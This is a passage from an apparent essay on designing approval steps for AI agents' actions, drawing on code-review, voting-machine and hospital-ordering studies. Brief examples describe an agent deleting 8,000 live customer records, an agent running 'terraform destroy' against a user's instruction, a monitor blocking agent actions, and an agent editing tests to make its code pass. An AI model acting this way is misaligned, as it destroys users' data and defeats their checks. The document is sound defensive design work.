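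The researchers also let the monitor block every action that it flagged or couldn't judge. With one agent, runs in which a harmful action took place fell from 52 to 6 of 120, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. This result also supports refusing an action without asking when software can detect that it breaks the user's rule. A person could then concentrate on the cases where the monitor lacks evidence, provided the prompt shows what is missing.

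### Review comments written by AI

Many teams now have an AI model comment on a code change before a person reviews it. These comments could point the reviewer to faults or draw attention away from faults the model missed.

An early experiment found signs of the second effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small programs with planted faults. The developers found a median of 50% of the faults, whether or not they started with comments from GPT-4. Those comments covered 42% of the faults on average, so developers who received them added very little. These developers saved no time, and their own comments clustered on the lines mentioned in GPT-4's comments. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 in reviews without AI help.

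In a third condition, the researchers wrote comments that identified every planted fault and told developers that an AI had written the comments. Developers kept nearly all of them, and their final reviews usually covered every fault. In this experiment, then, the quality of the final review depended mostly on the quality of the comments developers were given.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports a more favourable result from OpenAI, using a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. Contractors who started from the model's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than the model did by itself. But the contractors who started from the model's comments were also more likely to delete those comments than to add their own.

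Models have improved a great deal since then. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study in which models required to explain and fix faults had wrongly rejected an average of 60.7% of correct programs. A bug in that study's code left some of the benchmark's tests unrun, so some programs labelled correct were faulty. With corrected labels, newer models wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs. When they rejected a faulty program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time. These were short programming exercises, and a fault in a large project may depend on code that the model hasn't read.

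In large projects, AI review comments may also focus on the wrong things. Maddila and colleagues found that Meta's AI reviewer commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance, relative to human reviewers' priorities. In the open-source projects covered by *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower share than they adopted from people.

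A newer experiment, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), tested how comments affect a reviewer's decision. In it, 34 people accepted or rejected nine real code changes with advice from GPT-4o. They followed a bare recommendation 67% of the time and a recommendation with review comments 89% of the time. When the researchers added explanations attached to particular lines, agreement was 77%, although people rated this version the most trustworthy.

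Every recommendation in the experiment matched the project's real decision, so following it was always correct. The comments helped people accept good advice, but the experiment can't show whether they would have made bad advice more persuasive too. The drop from 89% to 77% could be due to chance. If it is real, the longer explanations gave people more to disagree with, which would be useful only when the advice is wrong.

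Evidence on what reviewers miss outside the flagged lines still comes mainly from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, which *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites on this point. The question has become more important as models have improved, because a reviewer who finds the comments nearly always right has less reason to look elsewhere. Maddila and colleagues have built a feature that highlights the few parts of a change that most need human attention. Testing it properly would require planting faults in the parts it doesn't highlight. Meanwhile, teams can show the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own, as Tufano and colleagues suggest.

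### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people who rely too much on AI are often making a reasonable trade between effort and risk. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer.

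As a simple model, suppose that a reviewer checks a change when

*p* × *L* > *k*,

where *p* is the chance they give to something being wrong, *L* is what an error would cost them and *k* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 5% and an error would cost them an hour's work, up to three minutes of checking is worthwhile. A reviewer who needs four minutes won't check, but will do so if the display cuts the time to two.

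A summary such as "I selected the old test records by date" doesn't lower *k*, because the developer still has to query the table to check the selection. A count of the matching rows by `is_test` lets the developer check it at a glance. Irrelevant material raises *k*. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, apparently because they felt obliged to check the fixes too. Collapsing the fixes by default removed the delay.

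But an explanation can also lower *p*, the reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error. If a fluent summary persuades them that the chance is only 2%, they will spend at most 1.2 minutes checking, so they will skip even the two-minute check. This could explain why participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

Easy checks may also draw attention away from more important ones. In the same study, participants often verified the parts that were easy to confirm, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Linking every claim to its evidence helps people check the claims on the screen, but it doesn't help them find a source that the agent never opened or a condition that it left out.

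Showing the evidence without a conclusion might avoid some of this false confidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences. They concentrated on the 280 sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, while people working alone judged 71.3% correctly. Showing people the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and selected quotations improved their accuracy when the fact-checker was right without reducing it when it was wrong.

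As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that included a verdict made them less accurate. The fact-checker was wrong about 40% of the time, which makes it a much worse guide than a good reviewing model. Still, the result favours showing the developer the row counts and a few of the matching customers, without assuring them that the command is safe.

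## Giving the reviewer something to check the change against

The preview's total of 8,400 rows will alarm a developer only if they expected far fewer, such as 400. The general claim is that people are better at finding errors when they compare a change with an independent statement of what they wanted than when they ask whether the change looks right. A statement is independent if it doesn't come from the person or system that made the change, so the same error is unlikely to appear in both.

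The closest experimental parallel comes from research on voting machines. Many of these machines show voters a record of their choices, on a screen or on paper, before those choices count. Researchers have secretly altered that record and given some voters a written list of candidates to vote for. Voters with a list can check the record against it line by line, while the others have to rely on memory, like a developer who has half forgotten what they asked the agent to do.

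### Altered review screens

Everett (2007), in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, altered the final screen of an electronic voting machine. In one experiment, the screen included two or eight contests that the voter had never seen, or left out two or eight that belonged there. In a later one, it showed a different candidate, or "None", in one, two or eight contests. These are the numbers of people who noticed:

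| Alteration | Full list | List that skips some contests | No list | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests added or removed | 14 of 27 (52%) | Not tested | 3 of 26 (12%) | 17 of 53 (32%) |
| Choices changed | 21 of 35 (60%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 37 of 100 (37%) |

The true rates may be lower, because Everett told people about the alterations before asking whether they had noticed them. Nobody recorded who looked at the screen, but the software timed each visit, and most people who missed the alterations had spent very little time there. Even so, 95% of participants in the later experiment said they had checked their ballot somewhat or very carefully. In the earlier experiment, 8 of 25 people noticed when two contests were altered, and 9 of 28 noticed when eight were. The number of alterations hardly mattered, which suggests that many of the people who missed them weren't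 comparing anything.

The list probably helped more here than it would in a real election, because people without one had to remember fictitious candidates they had picked a few minutes earlier, whereas real voters often know whom they support. The incomplete list is a warning for anyone designing an approval step. It told voters to skip some contests, and people who had it did about half as well as people with a full list, possibly because "None" looks normal on a ballot with deliberate gaps.

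### Printed ballots and spoken reminders

Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, distinguished between voters looking at their printed ballots and noticing errors on them. They set up a mock polling place in two Michigan libraries, using real voting machines modified to alter one of the 13 contests when printing each voter's choices on a paper ballot. An observer recorded whether each of the 241 participants looked at the paper for at least two seconds.

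| What participants received | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 36 of 91 (40%) | 6 of 91 (7%) |
| A sign above the ballot scanner | 4 of 30 (13%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| A spoken reminder to check, before voting | 14 of 30 (47%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| After printing: the paper is the official record | 23 of 25 (92%) | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| After printing: have you reviewed each selection? | 12 of 31 (39%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
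| A list, and the "official record" reminder | 13 of 13 (100%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| A list, and the "each selection" question | 20 of 21 (95%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |

The "official record" reminder got nearly everyone to look, but most of them still missed the error. Adding a list to that reminder raised the reporting rate from 16% to 38%, although the groups were so small that the difference could be due to chance. Adding a list to the "each selection" question raised the rate from 13% to 86%, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The sign and the early reminder had no measurable effect, and 11 of the 30 people in the sign group never noticed the sign. A prompt to compare should therefore appear at the moment of review.

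Bernhard and colleagues caution that the lists were random mixtures of candidates, so participants may have checked their ballots carefully because they were trying to follow instructions and vote for unfamiliar people. Eight of the 34 participants with a list ignored it and voted as they liked. Only one of the eight noticed the error, compared with 73% of those who followed the list. The eight may have been less careful in general, but the list also didn't show their own choices, so they couldn't check their ballots against it.

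Everyone with a list in that experiment also heard a reminder. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, provide the missing comparison. All 108 of their participants had a list, and the researchers reminded only some of them to check the printed ballot. Without reminders, 2% looked at it. With written and spoken reminders, 44% did. Altogether 25 people looked and 19 of those noticed an error, so the catch rate was

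share who looked × share of those who noticed = 0.231 × 0.76 ≈ 0.176.

Having a list didn't prompt people to use it. Longer ballots also discouraged people from looking at them. With five contests on the ballot, 33% looked at it, compared with 14% when there were forty.

People compare almost perfectly when the instructions make comparison the whole task. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told 64 people with lists to mark every difference between the printed ballot and how they had voted. The design called for 224 alterations among 1,440 contests. Participants missed three and wrongly marked one correct contest, a catch rate of 98.7% and a wrong refusal rate of about 0.1%. Everyone had both the list and the instruction, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

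To reach this accuracy, people spent an average of 57 seconds on five contests and 226 seconds on forty. At the pace of the longer ballot, 18 contests would take about 100 seconds. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes observations at a real polling place, where half the voters didn't inspect their 18-contest ballots and the other half inspected them for an average of 3.9 seconds. *On the security of ballot marking devices* (2019) warns that such uncontrolled observations can't reliably predict how many voters check their ballots, but four seconds is too short for anyone to compare 18 contests with a list.

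Asking reviewers to confirm more often doesn't seem to be a substitute for giving them something to check the change against. *Alternative Review Screen Design for Electronic Voting Systems* reports that having voters confirm each choice as they made it, with or without a final review, was about as effective as a final review alone.

### Instructions, checklists and tests in code review

A code reviewer rarely has a complete list of what a change should do, but an instruction can supply part of one. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of code for a sign-up page. The code had two security faults. It could write a user's password into an error log, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break quickly.

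| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security faults | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

The published claim that the instruction made reviewers "eight times more likely" to find a fault refers to odds. The share of faults found rose about four and a half times, from 12% without the instruction to 54% across the other three groups, which is still a very large effect for a one-sentence instruction.

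The checklists gave no reliable additional benefit, even though the shorter one listed only items relevant to the code. Some developers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Others didn't know enough to apply it, including one who considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A criterion doesn't help a reviewer who can't tell whether the change meets it, so the software should check this where it can.

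In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) asked developers to do three reviews with no guidance, a checklist, or a guided checklist that also explained how to do the review. Horizons' *Checklists make for better software* reports that checklists can help reviewers search for errors more efficiently if the task isn't too complex. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons that a simple checklist works better for complex changes than a guided one, which limits reviewers' own approach. The participants had little experience of code review, so the result may not hold for experts.

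Tests look like a better statement of what the code should do, because each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. In Google's *Test Driven Code Review* (2010), engineer Philip Zembrod recommended reading a change's tests before its code. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues tried this order in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019) with 92 participants, mostly developers, after planting faults in both the code and its tests.

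| Share of planted faults found | Tests first | Code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the code | 28% | 33% |
| Code that works but is hard to maintain | 8% | 21% |
| Bugs in the tests | 40% | 17% |

The difference for bugs in the code could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically reliable. Reading tests first therefore drew attention to the tests and away from the code's maintainability, without helping reviewers find its bugs. This doesn't contradict the voting results, because the tests came with the change and had faults of their own, so they were not an independent statement of what anyone wanted the code to do.

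### What to show beside the change

In the voting experiments, the best results came from a complete list, in view during the review, with an instruction to compare. An approval step can imitate this. For the customer table, it might show:

```
Your request:  "remove the old test records from the customer table"

                              Expected     Preview
Rows deleted                  about 400      8,400   MISMATCH
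Deleted rows that are
  live customers                      0      8,000   MISMATCH
Rows changed in other tables          0          0   OK
```

The software should save the developer's request when it is typed and quote it word for word in the prompt, as the prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment quoted the user's restriction. If the agent paraphrases the request, it could turn "old test records" into "old records" and drop the word the reviewer needs to spot the error. Grigorev's instruction was to delete only the new resources, and its conflict with `terraform destroy` would have been easier to see if a prompt had quoted the instruction next to the command.

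#### Expected quantities

A number is the quickest expectation to state. Before the agent starts, the software can prompt the developer for a rough estimate of how many records will be deleted. The prompt should come this early because a developer who has already seen the preview's figure of 8,400 may decide that there must have been a lot of old test records. That figure is 21 times the estimate, so the developer can tell that something is wrong without reading any SQL. An unexpected total also led Grigorev to stop his agent earlier on the evening of the deletion.

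An estimate will rarely be exact, so the software could treat anything from 200 to 800 as consistent with "about 400". A developer who can't estimate the number can often give a ceiling, such as 1,000. A narrower range catches more errors but also flags more harmless changes. Even a matching count doesn't show that the command selects the right records, since deleting 400 live customers instead of 400 test records would also match the estimate.

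#### Acceptance criteria and tests

An *acceptance criterion* covers that gap by stating a condition that the result must meet, such as "every deleted row has `is_test = true`". The database can check this for all 8,400 rows, which no reviewer would do by hand. One way to run this check is to make the deletion inside a *transaction*, a group of operations that the database can cancel as a whole, then check the result and cancel the transaction. On a busy table, a copy is safer because a trial deletion can delay other users.

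A single rule for every row is also easy for a person to apply. Six participants in Bernhard and colleagues' study wrote that they had caught an altered vote because they had voted for one party throughout and the ballot showed a vote for another.

For code, the criterion can be a test. In the discount example, the agent's version would fail a test of level 2 but pass one of level 3, so the tests should include the values at which the rule changes.

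#### Who made the mistake?

A reviewer who notices a mismatch may still think the mistake was their own. Of the 44 people who reported a discrepancy in Bernhard and colleagues' exit survey, five thought they could have caused it themselves. One wrote that they didn't remember voting in the contest but "very well may have". If the screen shows the saved request and estimate, the developer can check whether they asked for the larger deletion.

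These elements take time to write and read, so they suit the few changes that have to wait for a person. The display should also stay short, given how few people looked at the forty-contest ballot. It can show the mismatches first and collapse the criteria that the change meets. No voting experiment tested estimates or automatic checks, so the support for them comes from the general advantage of comparison and from cases like Grigorev's.

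### When the statement is missing, narrow or not independent

Unlike voters, who usually know whom they want before they see the printed ballot, a developer who asks for a friendlier sign-up page may not know what they want until they have seen a version they dislike. If the software demanded criteria in advance, the developer would write empty ones, such as "the page is friendly". Even in the clean-up, the preview might show that the sales team uses one of the test records for demonstrations. The developer should be able to revise the request, but the software should treat the revision as a new request, produce a new preview and keep the original wording visible. Otherwise the easiest way to clear the mismatch would be to change "about 400" to "about 8,400".

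Criteria can also narrow reviewers' attention to the problems they mention, a trade-off that Spadini and colleagues measured. Braz and colleagues planted only security faults, so their experiment can't show whether people looking for those overlooked ordinary bugs. The narrowing isn't inevitable, though, as Fregnan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a comment pointing out one bug didn't cause reviewers to overlook other types.

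Adding a criterion that nothing else should change would partly remedy this. For example, some databases automatically delete a customer's orders along with the customer. A developer who checks only the customer table wouldn't see the deleted orders, but the display's line for other tables would show them. Such a line might also have helped the pilots in Olson and Sarter's study, who tended to miss the automation's additional effects.

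The most serious problem arises when the agent that made the change also writes the criteria. If the agent misreads "old test records" as "records from before 2025", it may propose the criterion "every deleted row was created before 2025". The faulty `DELETE` meets this criterion, so the reviewer sees a tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' specification design had a similar weakness, because its ticks were based on the agent's account.

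The developer can avoid this by writing the criteria, or by approving them before the agent starts work. If that takes too long, a second model can draft them from the request without seeing the change, although it may misread a vague request the same way the agent does. The software should also stop the agent from editing an approved test to make its code pass, and show any proposed edit to a test as a separate pending change.

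Developers will often have to accept tests that the agent wrote along with the code. They have a good reason to read those tests first, since participants in Spadini and colleagues' study found more than twice as many faulty tests when they did so. One developer in that study preferred to read the code, "form my own opinion of what should be tested", and only then look at the tests. A developer reviewing an agent's change could form that opinion from the request before opening the code or the tests.

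## Designing the act of confirming: clicks, delays, re-entry and wording

After comparing the command with the request, the developer has to record a decision. The software can require one click, delay the button by a few seconds, make the developer retype a name, or require a second person to agree. Each takes more time or effort than the one before, and each catches only some errors.

| Form of confirmation | Error it can catch | Cost |
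|---|---|---|
| One click | An accidental command, or the wrong object if the dialog names it | A second or less |
| A click after a forced delay | The same, plus anything a few seconds of reading reveals | A few seconds every time, and some people turn to other work |
| Retyping a name or identifier | The wrong object, if the person doesn't just copy the text | About four to seven seconds |
| A second person's approval | Errors the first person missed, if the second judges separately | Another person's time, and a wait |

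The best evidence comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order drugs and tests in the wrong patient's electronic record. Unlike a developer reviewing an agent's command, these clinicians are confirming their own actions, so their results are a better guide to catching actions on the wrong object than to catching a faulty condition like the one in the `DELETE`.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

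Clinicians seldom report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital. Researchers now use the *retract-and-reorder* measure, which searches the order log for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) used this measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in a year. They checked 223 of the flagged events and found that 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders.

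Few of these errors are misclicks. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 studies, cites one in which interruptions led to more than 80% of wrong-patient orders, while choosing a neighbouring item in a list led to about 10%. Typically, a clinician opens a second record to deal with a question, then continues the original task in the wrong record. Norman lost his work in much the same way, when the active window wasn't the one he had in mind.

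The measure is seriously limited because it counts only errors that someone caught and corrected before they reached the patient, as Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders, notice 60 within minutes and never notice the other 40. A dialog that prevents 30 of the 60 would halve the measured rate, but all 40 unnoticed orders would still go through. The trials therefore depend on the assumption that noticed and unnoticed errors have the same causes, so that preventing one kind also prevents the other.

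An identity check also does not prevent other errors, such as a wrong dose. In one year at Spector and colleagues' health system, clinicians cancelled 11,537 orders and quickly placed them for another patient. They cancelled nearly ten times as many and reordered them for the same patient with a different dose, frequency or other detail.

### One click

Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group worked as usual. The second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to confirm them with one click. The third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before they could reach the order screen.

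The single click lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and retyping lowered them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because the events are rare, the rates fell by nearly the same percentages. Retyping added 6.6 seconds to a session.

A 16% reduction is small but useful for something that takes a second. It also shows that a dialog people see all day can help if it names the object. "Maria Lopez, female, 62" would surprise a clinician who is thinking of a young man, but "Are you sure you want to place an order?" would not. For the customer table, a one-click dialog that names the database could stop a developer who thinks they are working on a test copy, but it would not help one who knows the database is live and believes the command deletes only test records.

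### A click after a delay

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports on a forced delay tried in five New York emergency departments. At the start of each ordering session, a dialog showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number, and the clinician couldn't close it for 2.5 seconds. Retract-and-reorder events fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% below its starting level.

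This was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison. The initial fall remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a parallel control, so a general improvement in ordering is unlikely to explain it. The two-year figure is less certain because much else can change in an emergency department in that time, but it doesn't suggest that clinicians had stopped responding to the dialog altogether.

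According to NEJM Clinician, the dialog took 1.5 hours of physician time for each error averted, or 2.1 minutes per shift. Clinicians looked at the dialog for 4.2 seconds on average, which implies about 1,300 dialogs for each error averted. This measure counts only errors that the clinicians would have corrected themselves. Whether the time was well spent depends on how many unnoticed errors the dialog also prevented, which nobody measured.

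Clinicians in Green and colleagues' study backed out of about 5 in every 1,000 ordering sessions because they had the wrong patient, while the measured error rate fell by only 0.6 per 1,000 orders. Sessions and orders aren't the same unit, but the gap is large. Either the clinicians would have noticed most of these errors before placing an order anyway, or the measure misses most wrong-patient orders.

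#### How long to lock the button

In *Now Check Your Input* (2016), Sandy Gould and colleagues tested lockouts that made people pause before they could confirm what they had typed in a data-entry task. In a laboratory, the lockouts encouraged people to check their input, and longer lockouts made checking more likely. When the researchers repeated the experiment online with crowd workers, who were free to do other things, longer lockouts led people to switch to another task, which made the lockouts less effective.

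A developer at their desk is more like the online workers. If the software locks the approve button for thirty seconds, they will probably read their email and come back to press it. A delay of two or three seconds is safer, but it only helps if the screen shows something worth reading. In 2.5 seconds, a developer can read "8,000 live customers" but can't work out how many live customers match a date. The lockout should start when the preview appears, because otherwise it may run out while the database is still counting rows.

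If a dialog opens while the developer is typing in the same window, the next press of Enter can approve a command they haven't seen. A very short lockout, in which the dialog ignores the keyboard for the first half second or so, would prevent many of these accidental approvals while barely delaying the developer.

### Retyping a name or identifier

It isn't clear why retyping worked better than a click in Adelman and colleagues' trial. Clinicians may have had to think about who the patient was, or the task may have kept them at the screen longer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes an eight-week project in which clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth, and near-miss errors fell by 35%. Staff said that the box often made them realise they had the wrong patient before they typed anything. If so, much of the benefit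 comes from stopping people and showing them the name. Green and colleagues' 30% reduction, which involved no typing, is consistent with this, although the studies took place in different hospitals and can't be compared closely.

The project also found that re-entry initially added 6.2 seconds to a session, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system. They may have become quicker at typing or stopped thinking about what they typed.

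People can pass a retyping check without making the comparison it is meant to force. The alert in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* covered about three quarters of the screen but left the header of the open record visible. A clinician in the wrong record could copy the initials and birth year from that header, and they would match. Barcodes have a similar weakness. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, point out that staff can scan a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, which satisfies the software without confirming who is in the bed.

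Developer tools often use the same technique. GitHub, for example, asks people to type a repository's name before deleting it. This is a sensible guard against deleting the wrong repository, particularly when people remember the name of the one they meant to delete. If the dialog shows the name directly above the box, they can copy it without recalling it.

Retyping the table's name would not catch the error in the `DELETE` command, because the agent chose the right table but the wrong rows. The developer would correctly type `customers` and still delete 8,000 customer records. The text to retype has to include the part that could be wrong. Typing "delete 8000 live customers" would at least make the number hard to overlook, although no trial has tested this.

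### Answering before seeing the proposal

The software can make reviewers give their own answer before seeing the proposed one, instead of having them copy an answer from the screen. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who had to find lower-carbohydrate substitutes for ingredients in meals. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong. In one design, people made their own choice before seeing the advice and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the advice, and in a third, they had to ask for it.

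Together, the three designs reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed, compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but people still followed some of it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Because the main comparison pools the three designs, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from committing to an answer first.

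Hospitals have also tried alerts that ask for the diagnosis a drug is meant to treat, instead of asking whether this is the right patient. A clinician in the wrong record will often find no diagnosis that fits. Lambert (2022) reports that after such alerts were introduced, wrong-patient orders that clinicians abandoned and then placed in another record rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. Retractions of orders already placed changed only slightly, which would be expected if the alerts helped clinicians catch errors they would otherwise have missed, because unnoticed errors are not retracted. But clinicians may also have abandoned correct orders to avoid the question, so the result is only suggestive.

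Asking the developer to estimate the number of deletions before seeing the preview is enough to get a prior answer of this kind. The question is worth the few seconds it takes only when a change is hard to reverse, because reviewers who have to answer one before every file edit will soon type anything to dismiss it.

### Cues that do not interrupt

A cue can also stay on screen while people work, without requiring a response. Patient photographs are the best-studied example. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analysed 2.6 million orders from a Boston emergency department. Retract-and-reorder events occurred 133 times per 100,000 orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph and 186 times when it didn't. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of such an event were 43% lower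 with a photograph.

The study was observational, so patients with photographs may have differed from those without in ways that the adjustment missed. The most urgent patients were less likely to have a photograph, and clinicians made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients, so this known difference would hide some of the photographs' benefit.

Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar association in three children's hospitals, with adjusted odds 40% lower when there was a photograph. The overall error rate also fell by 24% after the full launch, from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 ordering sessions, but something besides photographs probably contributed to that drop. Only 16.7% of sessions in the whole study had a photograph, which implies about a third at most after the launch. A 40% reduction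 in a third of sessions would lower the overall rate by about 13%.

A randomised trial has since tested patient photographs. Its registration, NCT03626766, as copied on Syfrah, lists 10,426 participants and four groups: no photograph, a photograph in the banner at the top of the record, a photograph in a pop-up alert, and both. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports the results of a study with the same four groups and lead researcher, Jason Adelman. All three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner worked about as well as the pop-up. Adelman told AHRQ that adding the pop-up to the banner helped slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and was probably not worth the interruptions. AHRQ doesn't give the size of the reductions, so the observational estimates of about 40% remain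 unconfirmed.

More distinctive names can also help prevent mix-ups. Hospitals used to register newborns as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson", which are easy to confuse in a list. Columbia University describes a before-and-after study in which a 50-bed neonatal unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a near-miss wrong-patient order fell by 36%.

A cue can also warn about duplicates. In a 2019 study of an emergency department, Steven Horng and colleagues changed the order screen to highlight tests already ordered for the patient. Unintended duplicates fell by about half for laboratory tests and by about 40% for imaging, with no clear change for medicines. This was another comparison over time without randomisation. The highlight appears beside the item the clinician is about to tick, and only when there is a duplicate.

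Restricting how people work has been less effective. US guidance from 2016 recommended letting clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues removed this advice from the updated version for two reasons. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit didn't reduce errors, and clinicians reported getting around it by using a colleague's login. The update strongly recommends patient photographs.

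A developer's screen can carry similar cues. The window could have a red border whenever the agent is connected to the live database, and the company could name its databases `customers-live` and `customers-practice` instead of `db1` and `db2`. These cues add no extra step to each decision, so they suit routine commands that don't justify a dialog. However, they show only where a command will run, not what it will do.

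### Would the message change if the action were wrong?

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money, the loan's entire outstanding principal. Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 decision in the resulting case describes how three people approved the payment.

To pay the interest in Citibank's loan software, the staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full. They intended to divert the principal to an internal account so that only the interest would leave the bank. This required changing three fields, but they changed only one. The contractor who entered the payment, a second contractor who checked it and the Citibank manager who gave final approval all believed that one field was enough.

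The software warned that funds would be "sent out of the bank" and asked whether to continue. Furman noted that the warning didn't give the amount or say that it equaled the loan's principal. The staff expected money to leave the bank because they were paying interest. The warning would have been equally true if they had filled in every field correctly, so answering yes was reasonable and didn't help them find their mistake.

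This suggests a test for any confirmation message. The designer writes the message as it would appear for the correct action and for the most likely wrong one. If the two versions are the same, the message can't help anyone tell the actions apart. Citibank's warning fails this test, but a message reading "$7.8 million in interest and $894 million in principal will leave the bank" passes, because the message for the correct action would give the principal as zero.

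"Are you sure?" always fails this test. The agent's permission prompt with the bare `DELETE` command also fails if the reader doesn't know what the table contains. The one-click alert in Adelman and colleagues' trial passes for wrong-patient errors, because it shows a different patient's name when the clinician is in the wrong record.

The test only rules out messages that would be useless to an attentive reader, and a message that passes may still go unread. Traders have overridden warnings that stated large amounts, and people pay less attention to any dialog as it repeats, even one designed to attract notice.

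#### Buttons and defaults

A button's label should state the consequence of pressing it, because people who skip the text still have to look at the button. "Delete 8,400 customers" includes a warning that "Yes", "OK" and "Continue" lack. Naming the action also prevents confusion in a dialog that asks "Cancel this payment?" above buttons marked "OK" and "Cancel", where someone who wants to stop the payment may press "Cancel" and let it proceed.

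For a change that is hard to reverse, the default button, which the Enter key activates, should leave everything as it is, and so should pressing Escape or closing the window. A developer who presses Enter by reflex then loses a few seconds requesting the change again, instead of deleting the customer records. For changes that are easy to undo, "approve" is a reasonable default, although such changes rarely need a dialog.

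If the "No" button ends the agent's whole task, developers will hesitate to press it over a small doubt. A button labeled "Don't run this; show me the rows" lets them stop the command and inspect the data instead.

These points about labels and defaults follow from how slips happen and from ordinary design practice. The hospital trials didn't vary labels or defaults, so there is no measure of how much each point helps.

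### A second person

Citibank's procedure should have caught the error if the three people's judgements had been independent. Suppose one reviewer catches a share *c*₁ of harmful changes, and a second catches a share *c*₂ of those that the first missed. Together they catch

*c*₁ + (1 − *c*₁) × *c*₂.

If each reviewer catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, two reviewers catch 75% and a third raises that to 87.5%. But if the second reviewer shares the first one's misunderstanding, *c*₂ is close to zero and the pair catches little more than one reviewer would. At Citibank, all three people had the same wrong belief about the software, so a fourth person with that belief wouldn't have helped.

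Adding a second approver can make review worse if each person relies on the other to look carefully. If a reviewer who knows that nobody else will check catches half of harmful changes, two independent reviewers must each catch about 29% to match that. If they each catch less, the single reviewer is the better choice.

Wrong refusals add up in the same way. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of harmless changes and both must approve a change, the pair refuses up to 9.75% of harmless changes.

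#### Evidence from hospital double-checks

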